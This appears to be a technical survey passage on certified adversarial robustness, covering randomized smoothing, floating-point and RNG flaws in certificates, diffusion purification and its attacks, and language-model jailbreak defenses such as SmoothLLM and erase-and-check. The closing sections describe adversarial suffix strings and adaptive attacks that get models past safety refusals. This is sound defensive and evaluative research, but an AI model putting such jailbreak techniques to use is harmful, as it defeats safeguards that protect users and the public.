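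Blur combines in the same way. When two Gaussian blurs are applied in a row, their variances add. But an attacker can only add blur, so the noise should also be one-sided, and Li, Rimanic and colleagues found that drawing the blur variance from an exponential distribution works better than drawing it from a Gaussian one. For two classes, let m be the average variance of the random blur and a the variance that the attacker adds. The attacker can increase the share of any set of blurred copies by a factor of at most e^(a/m). If the base classifier mislabels 10% of the copies, that share must grow fivefold to reach 50%, so the prediction is safe for every a below m · ln 5, or about 1.6m.

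Rotation is harder because a computer has to interpolate between pixels each time it rotates an image, so rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 15 once. Li, Rimanic and colleagues handled this by checking many sampled angles and proving an upper bound on how much the image can differ at the angles in between, which the certificate then has to allow for. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of images as correctly classified at every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

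Such a certificate covers only the transformations that the defender chose in advance. A certificate for rotation doesn't automatically cover a rotation combined with a small change to the pixels. The framework can certify some combinations, but the defender has to know which ones to specify.

### True certificates for wrong answers

The smoothing theorem guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class with a 75% vote for every input. At σ = 0.5, the usual formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34. Certified accuracy reveals this problem on a test set because it counts only correct predictions. A deployed system has no true labels to compare with, so its operator sees only a prediction and a radius, which may both look reassuring.

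A certificate can force an error if the certified region contains inputs that belong to another class. Suppose a photograph shows a distant speed-limit sign, and changing the 30 to an 80 alters eight pixels by 40 levels in each colour channel. The two pictures are 0.77 apart in ℓ2 distance. If the system certifies one of them to a radius of 1.0, it must give both the same label, so the radius is too large and one of the labels is wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 might contain no other genuine image or might contain the entire dataset, so a user can't interpret it without knowing how far apart the classes are. An evaluator can at least look for pairs of test images from different classes that are closer together than the radii the system reports.

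An attacker can also aim for a certified wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, developed an attack that is not bound by the ℓ2 limit. To keep the change inconspicuous, it penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in each colour channel's average, and differences between the channels, so the change resembles a smooth pattern of light and shade. The attack also lowers the average loss for a chosen wrong class over 400 noisy copies, so that this class wins the vote by a wide margin.

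For images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always produced a wrong label when it could change the three colour channels separately, and 98.5% of the time when it had to change them equally. These rates aren't comparable with those of ordinary attacks, because the attack had no fixed distance limit, and they are less important than the size of the certificates.

| Dataset | σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, attacked images |
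|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, an operator who trusted only images with large radii would tend to reject natural images and accept attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images always had larger radii on average, but their own figures contradict this for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes as targets on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. A threshold on the radius would have caught some of the ImageNet attacks they did find.

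These certificates are all correct, since no small change to the attacked image alters its label, but the attacker made a large change to the original image. Ghiasi and colleagues also used the attack against a defense with deterministic certificates, so replacing smoothing with another certification method doesn't solve the problem.

Certificates can also help attackers by showing how far they have to move an image. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker needn't waste queries on shorter changes. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. It produced norm-minimizing adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and shortened the median change by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That helps against black-box attackers, but anyone who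 has the weights can compute the certificates.

### Rounding errors in the noisy copies

The proof treats pixel values and noise as real numbers, while computers round them. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that this can produce certificates that are badly wrong. Their example is a base classifier with a single input x. It returns class 1 if

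(x − 210/255) + 210/255 = x,

and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, the equation always holds and the classifier always returns class 1. On a computer, subtracting 210/255 can destroy the last few digits of x, and adding it back doesn't restore them.

If x is itself the sum of 210/255 and some noise, the computer has already rounded those digits away, and the equation holds almost every time. The classifier therefore assigns nearly all noisy copies of 210/255 to class 1. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, or 1.26 with a cruder confidence bound. But only 46% of noisy copies of 0 satisfy the equation, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at 0, which is only 0.82 away and within both certified radii.

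The rounding leaves a trace of the original value in each noisy copy. The proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images being hard to tell apart, but across thousands of pixels these traces can make the copies almost perfectly distinguishable. Voráček and Hein found that at σ = 1, most brightness levels have another level at most 2 away that could have produced fewer than 99% of their noisy values. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image differ in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could have come from the other is below 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million.

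Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that recognizes noisy copies of particular images. They grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and tested 1,000 images. The usual procedure certified all of them as correctly classified at a radius of 3, although every one had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier needs only standard network layers. A dishonest vendor who knew the test set could combine it with an ordinary network, and the combined model would behave normally on all other images. An evaluator can defeat this particular trick by certifying images that the vendor has never seen.

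The fault seems to matter much less for networks that weren't built to exploit it. Voráček and Hein propose a sound procedure for inputs with a limited number of levels, such as ordinary image files. It runs at essentially the same speed as the usual procedure and gave very similar certificates for the networks they tested. They argue convincingly that there is no reason to keep using the unsound version for images.

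Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found a different rounding fault, in the calculation of the radius itself. If the computed radius is slightly larger than the true one, an adversarial example can lie between the two. Their attack moves an input towards the decision boundary, to the edge of the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers. It succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23% for a linear classifier trained on MNIST, and on up to 15% for a neural network with certificates from a standard verification program. These tests computed the length of each change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic; when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead, the rates were lower but not zero.

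Some of these violations appear only in the 13th decimal place and would make no practical difference. But the rounding errors varied with the model and the number of operations, and reached as high as 1,000, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

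Deterministic networks like the one by Hu and colleagues are less vulnerable to rounding errors. Voráček and Hein estimate that rounding introduces an error of around 10⁻⁸ in each layer. These errors barely grow from layer to layer because no layer magnifies differences. Software can also track them and subtract them from the certified radius.

### Dependent draws and bad random numbers

Voráček and Hein's procedure still assumes a source of independent, unbiased random bits. A software bug can violate this assumption even without an attacker. Suppose 100 worker processes each draw 1,000 noisy copies, but all start from the same random seed. The program counts 100,000 draws, though only 1,000 are distinct. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes for one class, it reports a radius of 1.145, although the 1,000 distinct draws support only 0.989.

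Someone who controls the random-number generator can do far more damage. If the true vote splits 60 to 40, he can pass on only the draws that give the first class. CERTIFY then counts a unanimous vote and returns a radius of 1.91 instead of about 0.13. Testing the mean and standard deviation of the noise might not reveal this, because the selection could affect only a few directions out of thousands. An auditor should therefore repeat the certification with his own generator and seed, chosen after the vendor hands over the model.

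The base classifier must also label each noisy copy independently of the others. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 from then on, which would easily receive a false certificate. A developer could break the same rule by accident with batch normalization, a layer in many networks that, during training, rescales each image using averages over the whole batch. If the developer leaves the layer in training mode, the label of one noisy copy depends on the others in its batch, and the confidence bound no longer applies.

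### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security and may even harm it. Besides the problems with wrong answers and mismatched distances, they object to how researchers present the results. An operator who reads "guarantee" or "certified defense" may assume the system is protected against attacks in general and decide that no other security measures are necessary. Cullen and colleagues fear that certification could become "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safe but provides little protection.

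They also say that published results don't help a user choose a method. Papers rarely compare the time, memory and parallel hardware that different kinds of certificate need. An annual competition makes this comparison for verification methods based on bounding a network's layers, with shared code and prescribed hardware, but it doesn't include randomized smoothing. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet also may not carry over to the images a particular user cares about.

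These criticisms of how people use certificates are fair, but the claim about harm is mostly a prediction. Cullen and colleagues support it with an analogy to privacy guarantees, which companies can turn into advertising, rather than a study of operators who relied on a certificate and neglected other measures. Several of the technical objections also apply to every other defense. For example, an adversarially trained network can be confidently wrong, and its measured accuracy is tied to one distance.

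The main reply is that a narrow guarantee is still worth having if other people can check it. For example, a paper might claim that a smoothed classifier keeps its label within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, with a failure probability of 0.001 per image. That claim is precise enough for an outsider to recompute with new noise, and its truth doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to attack the model. Cullen and colleagues consider a version of this reply, that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They agree but expect the misunderstandings to outweigh the benefit.

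However, they go too far when they argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user gets. On test images with known labels, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and no attack can provide such a bound. They also agree that an attacker confined to the certified distance can't change the prediction.

A certificate's practical value depends on whether anything limits the attacker to changes within the certified radius. A stranger who uploads a photograph can change it as much as he likes, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is only the researcher's assumption. In that setting, the certificate measures the model's stability but doesn't prevent larger changes. It would offer more protection in a system that holds a trusted copy of each image and rejects any submission that differs from it by more than the certified radius, although such a system could often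 just classify the trusted copy.

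## Diffusion purification and perturbed prompts: one method, two kinds of claim

A diffusion model that removes noise from images can be part of a heuristic defense or a certified one, depending on how the defender runs it. Random changes to a text prompt can also be part of either kind of defense.

### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, one of the defenses that Lucas and colleagues later tested with fixed noise. It uses a diffusion model that someone else has already trained to generate pictures. During training, the model sees images x₀ mixed with Gaussian noise ε,

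x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t goes from 1 to 1,000. The model learns to predict the noise from x_t and t. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and works backwards, removing some of the predicted noise at each step and usually adding a little fresh noise.

DiffPure starts from the submitted image instead of pure noise. On CIFAR-10, it adds noise up to t = 100, runs 100 random denoising steps back to t = 0, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. It must add enough noise to remove the attacker's change without erasing the object in the picture. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise at t = 100 corresponds to σ = 0.17.

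Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure, but neither is a certificate. The first is that adding noise never makes the distributions of adversarial and clean images less alike. It doesn't establish how similar they are at t = 100, and it doesn't apply to individual images. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it can't show that purification brings the image closer to the original.

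In practice, purification moves the image further from the clean original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* measured an average ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 of 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. Most of this movement is random. With the noise fixed, images that started within about 1.0 of their common centre ended up within about 0.24. This contraction offers some protection because it makes different versions of an image more alike.

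### How the attacked accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, using an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 20 noise draws per gradient. Accuracy was 70.6%, five points above the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. The attack required a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, but storing every intermediate value takes too much memory. They therefore used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards along the chain to recover the gradient. The gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

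*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead used a surrogate process, in which the attacker replaces the long chain with a few larger denoising steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed the exact gradient. Both saved only the image and the noise at each step and recomputed everything else during backpropagation, which takes extra computing time.

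| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, 20 draws | adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | adjoint | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | surrogate | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | surrogate | 46.8% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, scored on one run | PGD with automatic step sizes, 20 draws | exact | 45.7% |
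| Du and colleagues, scored on 50 runs | same | exact | 42.8% |

The first four rows show that both the attack and the gradient had to change to lower accuracy substantially. Switching from AutoAttack to PGD while keeping the adjoint gradient did not lower accuracy, and switching to the surrogate gradient while keeping AutoAttack lowered it by only seven points. An evaluator who varied one setting at a time would have concluded that the original figure was roughly right.

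Exact gradients then made less difference, although published comparisons differ on how much. Li, Sun and colleagues compare their robust accuracy of 45.8% with 51.1%, Lee and Kim's result for a larger classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* compares the same 45.8% with 46.8%, Lee and Kim's result for the smaller classifier. Doubling the number of draws left robust accuracy at 45.6%, and doubling the number of steps left it at 46.2%. This plateau doesn't prove that the true robust accuracy is 45%, because the same kind of plateau misled evaluators of random transformations.

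Du and colleagues lowered the figure again by changing how they scored the finished images. They treat the defense as a deterministic classifier that averages its class scores over unlimited purification runs, and they approximate that average with 50 runs. Averaging raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% but reduced accuracy under attack by three points. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 510 images, which would give a standard error of about two points. On a version of DiffPure with a different diffusion model, accuracy under the same attack was 40.2% with one run and 35.3% with scores averaged over 50.

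Better scoring can also make an attack look weaker. *DiffAttack* (2023), an early attack on diffusion purifiers, reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran it with their own scoring, accuracy was 55.5% on one run and 61.6% over 50 runs. They warn that an evaluation overstates an attack's success if it counts the defense as beaten the first time a random run fails. Many of this attack's images apparently fooled the defense on some runs but not on average.

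DiffPure's ImageNet result has been retested less thoroughly. Nie and colleagues reported 40.9% at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and Lee and Kim found 38.7%. But Lee and Kim's attack took only 20 steps on ImageNet, a tenth as many as on CIFAR-10.

### How much of the remaining accuracy comes from randomness

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the exact noise the defense would draw. They compared two versions of DiffPure, one that adds fresh noise at every denoising step and one that adds noise only at the start. The version that adds noise only at the start lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise, while the other kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise in the denoising steps. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, accuracy fell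 to 16.8% in this setting.

The 16.8% shows that the purifier removes few adversarial changes when the attacker knows the noise in advance. The deployed defense's robust accuracy may be higher, because an attacker normally can't predict fresh noise and an image tailored to one draw may fail on another. Liu, Liu and colleagues also ran a short 20-step attack without knowledge of the noise. Accuracy was 69.0% with one draw per step and 56.0% with ten, so a good part of the apparent robustness came from gradient noise that averaging could remove.

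Better attacks also reversed some of the advice on how to build these defenses. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier, but under Lee and Kim's attack, one such classifier was 69.0% accurate by itself and 58.2% accurate with DiffPure in front of it. Another purifier, GDMP, steers each denoising step to keep the result similar to the submitted image. This raises clean accuracy, but it also preserves more of the attacker's change. Under PGD, accuracy was 38.4% without steering, 24.1% with standard steering and 6.9% with steering based on structural similarity.

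### Newer purifiers and their attacks

Lee and Kim also proposed their own defense, which purifies the image eight times with increasing amounts of noise and combines ten such runs. It kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.0% for a strong adversarially trained network. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that broke DiffPure. Lee and Kim did run several other attacks, but these were evidently weaker, leaving more than 80% accuracy. The objection still holds because nobody had designed an attack for the new defense.

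*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 69.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and compares it with a previous best of 39.2%. The attack behind the 69.1% uses BPDA, so it only approximates the purifier's gradient. The paper acknowledges this and compensates with up to 200 steps in a related test, but more steps don't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. Under BPDA, DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy and GDMP kept 75.6%, but Lee and Kim's gradient reduced GDMP's figure to 24.1%. PurSAMERE's 69.1% should therefore be compared with the BPDA figures rather than with DiffPure's 45.8%. The paper also reports high accuracy under another attack, which uses 20 steps.

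The defense from *Stochastic Security*, which uses a long series of noisy updates, shows how large the error can be. It had 54.9% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but when Du and colleagues attacked a defense of the same type with exact gradients, that defense had 6.1% accuracy.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, claim an advantage of more than 20 points over earlier purifiers. Their method replaces the previous noise with entirely new noise at each step. Accuracy under attack rose steadily as they increased the share of new noise, and they conclude that randomness improves robustness. But more randomness also makes the gradient noisier, so accuracy would rise in the same way if the attack were getting weaker. In one of their comparisons, the attacker differentiates through five denoising steps while the defense uses 100. An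 attack with exact gradients and a test with fixed noise would separate the two explanations.

Evaluations have improved, but not consistently. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws, and warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses. It still uses AutoAttack to compare its purifier with adversarial training, although this comparison, by its own account, favours the purifier.

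Keeping the purifier secret doesn't help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, created adversarial images using one public diffusion purifier and submitted them to defenses that used other purifiers. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without any queries to the target. All the systems had the same classifier behind the purifier, so the purifier was the only part the attacker didn't know.

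### One denoising step inside each vote

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used the same kind of diffusion model to obtain a certificate. They combined the model, acting as a denoiser, with an ordinary classifier and used the pair as the base classifier in randomized smoothing. Neither needs further training.

The method works because a diffusion model's noisy image is a rescaled version of the noisy copy that smoothing uses:

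√ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε = √ᾱ_t · (x + σε), where σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t.

To label one noisy copy, the defender follows these steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise with the chosen σ to the image.
2. Find the t for which (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t equals σ², and multiply the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t. The denoiser then receives exactly the amount of noise it expects at that t.
3. Run the denoiser once and subtract all the predicted noise.
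4. Classify the result.

Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the standard deviation of the noise. For σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, ᾱ_t must be 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5, which the usual schedule reaches at about t = 260. A mistake in this conversion would lower accuracy but not invalidate the certificate, because everything after step 1 is part of the base classifier. The defender then counts the labels and computes a radius as usual.

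Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that denoising in a single step was better for classification than denoising in many steps, even though it gives a blurrier image, because the longer process adds details that may belong to another class. The certified accuracies below use the best σ for each radius, with clean accuracy in brackets. The CIFAR-10 figures were obtained with some fine-tuning of the classifier on denoised images.

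| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.3% (91.2%) | – |
| 0.5 | 65.5% (91.2%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 35.5% (81.5%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | – | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | – | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | – | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Without fine-tuning, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 was 63.0%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at the same radius was 22 points above the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019. "For free" means that the method needs no additional training, but it still relies on large pretrained models. The ImageNet classifier had about 300 million parameters and had learned from a larger collection of images, and the denoiser was even bigger.

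### Comparing the two claims

DiffPure's 43% and the certified 65.5% are both for CIFAR-10, but they are not directly comparable. The 43% is an upper bound on robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, while the 65.5% is a lower bound at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers only much smaller ℓ∞ changes. Lee and Kim also attacked DiffPure at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which allows a comparison at the same distance.

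| | DiffPure | One-step denoising with a certified vote |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | at most 79.5% | at least 65.5% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | at most 43% | no useful certificate |
| What could change the figure | a stronger attack | a sharper proof or more draws |
| Denoiser runs for one prediction | 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Denoiser runs to obtain the figure, per image | 400,000, plus gradients | 10,000 to 100,000 |

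At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, either defense could be more robust. The systems also use different classifiers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of how each one runs a denoiser.

The last row is surprising because certification has a reputation for being slow. A PGD attack of 200 steps with 20 draws requires 4,000 gradients, each through 100 denoising steps. A certificate from 10,000 draws requires a fortieth as many denoiser runs and no gradients. For a long purification chain, a credible attack therefore takes much more computation than a certificate. In deployment, however, a single DiffPure prediction takes less computation than a vote over more than 100 copies.

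DiffPure could also be certified, because it begins by adding Gaussian noise to the image. A defender could run it 10,000 times on an image, count the labels and apply the usual formula. At σ = 0.17, the largest possible ℓ2 radius would be about 0.54, and each certificate would take a million denoiser runs. The original claim was about ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, which can move an image by ten times σ in ℓ2 distance, too far for any realistic number of draws to certify at this noise level.

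The many random steps also contribute less than DiffPure's design suggests. Li, Sun and colleagues replaced them with a single deterministic step, which makes DiffPure almost identical to one vote of the certified method. Clean accuracy rose from 90.5% with 100 random steps to 91.8% with the single step, while accuracy under attack fell from 45.8% to 41.4%. Part of that four-point drop may be because the extra randomness had made the attack harder.

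### SmoothLLM and the fragile attack string

Language models refuse many harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get an answer by adding a string of seemingly meaningless characters found by automated search. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that such strings often stop working when a few characters change. Their defense makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A checker classifies each answer by whether it complies with a harmful request, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that match the majority classification.

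In their tests, the success rate of these search-generated strings fell below 1% on several models. The defense requires one model run per copy, and answers to ordinary questions get worse as the share of changed characters rises.

The paper also gives a guarantee, but it depends on an assumption about the attack. A string is "k-unstable" if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Suppose the whole prompt has m characters, the attack string has s of them, and the defense changes M at random. The probability that a copy is safe is then

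Σ_{i ≥ k} C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (This ignores the small chance that a character is replaced by itself.) The binomial distribution then gives the probability that most copies are safe. For a prompt of 200 characters with an attack string of 80 and ten random changes, the formula gives these results:

| Changes needed to disable the string (k) | One copy is safe | Majority of 11 copies is safe |
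|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 84% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 62% | 80% |
| 5 | 36% | 17% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on k, which the attacker influences by choosing the string. If a single copy is more likely to be unsafe than safe, voting makes the defense worse. A defender can measure k for known strings, but those measurements don't bound k for future attacks. The assumption is least plausible for a manipulative request in ordinary language, because a few typos leave it readable.

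The assumption is also hard to avoid. Image smoothing doesn't need it because the noisy copies of nearby images overlap heavily, but SmoothLLM's copies overlap far less. If the defense changes 5% of the characters, any character the attacker altered survives in 95% of the copies. A worst-case model could respond to that one character, so the vote on the original prompt doesn't guarantee anything about the vote on the altered prompt. At this noise level, no proof can cover every model and every one-character change.

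*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that the k-unstable assumption rarely holds in practice. It instead allows a changed string to succeed with a small probability, estimated from attack data. The resulting number is more believable for those attacks, but the guarantee still depends on future attacks behaving like past ones.

### Certificates that cover every edit of a given size

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proved a guarantee without any assumption about the attack string. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless. To protect against added strings of up to d tokens (words or parts of words), it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of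 them.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The filter therefore catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original, whatever the added tokens are. Certified accuracy on harmful requests is the filter's accuracy on unmodified ones, and can be computed without sampling. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and added strings of up to 20 tokens, the method certifiably detected 93% of harmful prompts and accepted 94% of harmless ones.

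The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the counts are:

| Permitted insertion | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The 94% acceptance rate shows that the errors are far from independent when the method checks for strings at the end of a prompt, but false alarms still become more likely as the number of versions grows.

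For text classifiers, a defender can bound word changes by hiding most of the words. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed RanMASK, which hides a random selection of words in each copy and takes a vote over the copies. A changed word can affect a copy only if it remains visible. If a text has n words, each copy shows h of them and the attacker changes d, the leading class loses at most

1 − C(n − d, h) / C(n, h)

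of the vote. With ten of 100 words visible, changing five words can cost the leading class 41.6% of the vote. The prediction is therefore safe if that class starts with more than 91.6%. With half of the words visible, even one changed word can cost 50% of the vote, and no certificate is possible. As with image noise, a larger guarantee requires the classifier to work with less information. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in AG News against any change of five words, but only two words on a set of short film reviews.

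These votes need many copies of each text, and running a large language model on all of them takes a lot of compute. The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues could reduce that compute if an average guarantee is enough.

| Method | Changes covered | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | a particular attack string | the string fails after k changes |
| Erase-and-check | any d tokens added in the permitted places | the filter flags the original request |
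| RanMASK | any d changed words | a large enough majority in the vote |

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses for language models, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. SmoothLLM wasn't among them, but the result suggests that a low success rate for older attack strings is weak evidence that a defense will resist attackers who know how it works.

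*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found the same problem with images when it tested defenses that need little compute on AI agents that read pictures of web-shop pages. With Gaussian noise added to the page, accuracy was 39.6% when the attacker didn't know about the defense, but fell to 12.1% when the attacker knew which defense the agent used. With JPEG compression, it fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. The test covered only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for the noise defense under the adapted attack runs from 5% to 20%, but this is still well below the interval for the original attack.

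Neither evaluation contradicts erase-and-check or RanMASK, whose guarantees hold for every edit within the stated limit. But a person can exceed that limit by rewriting the whole request, and if the filter doesn't recognize the new wording as harmful, erase-and-check provides no guarantee for it.
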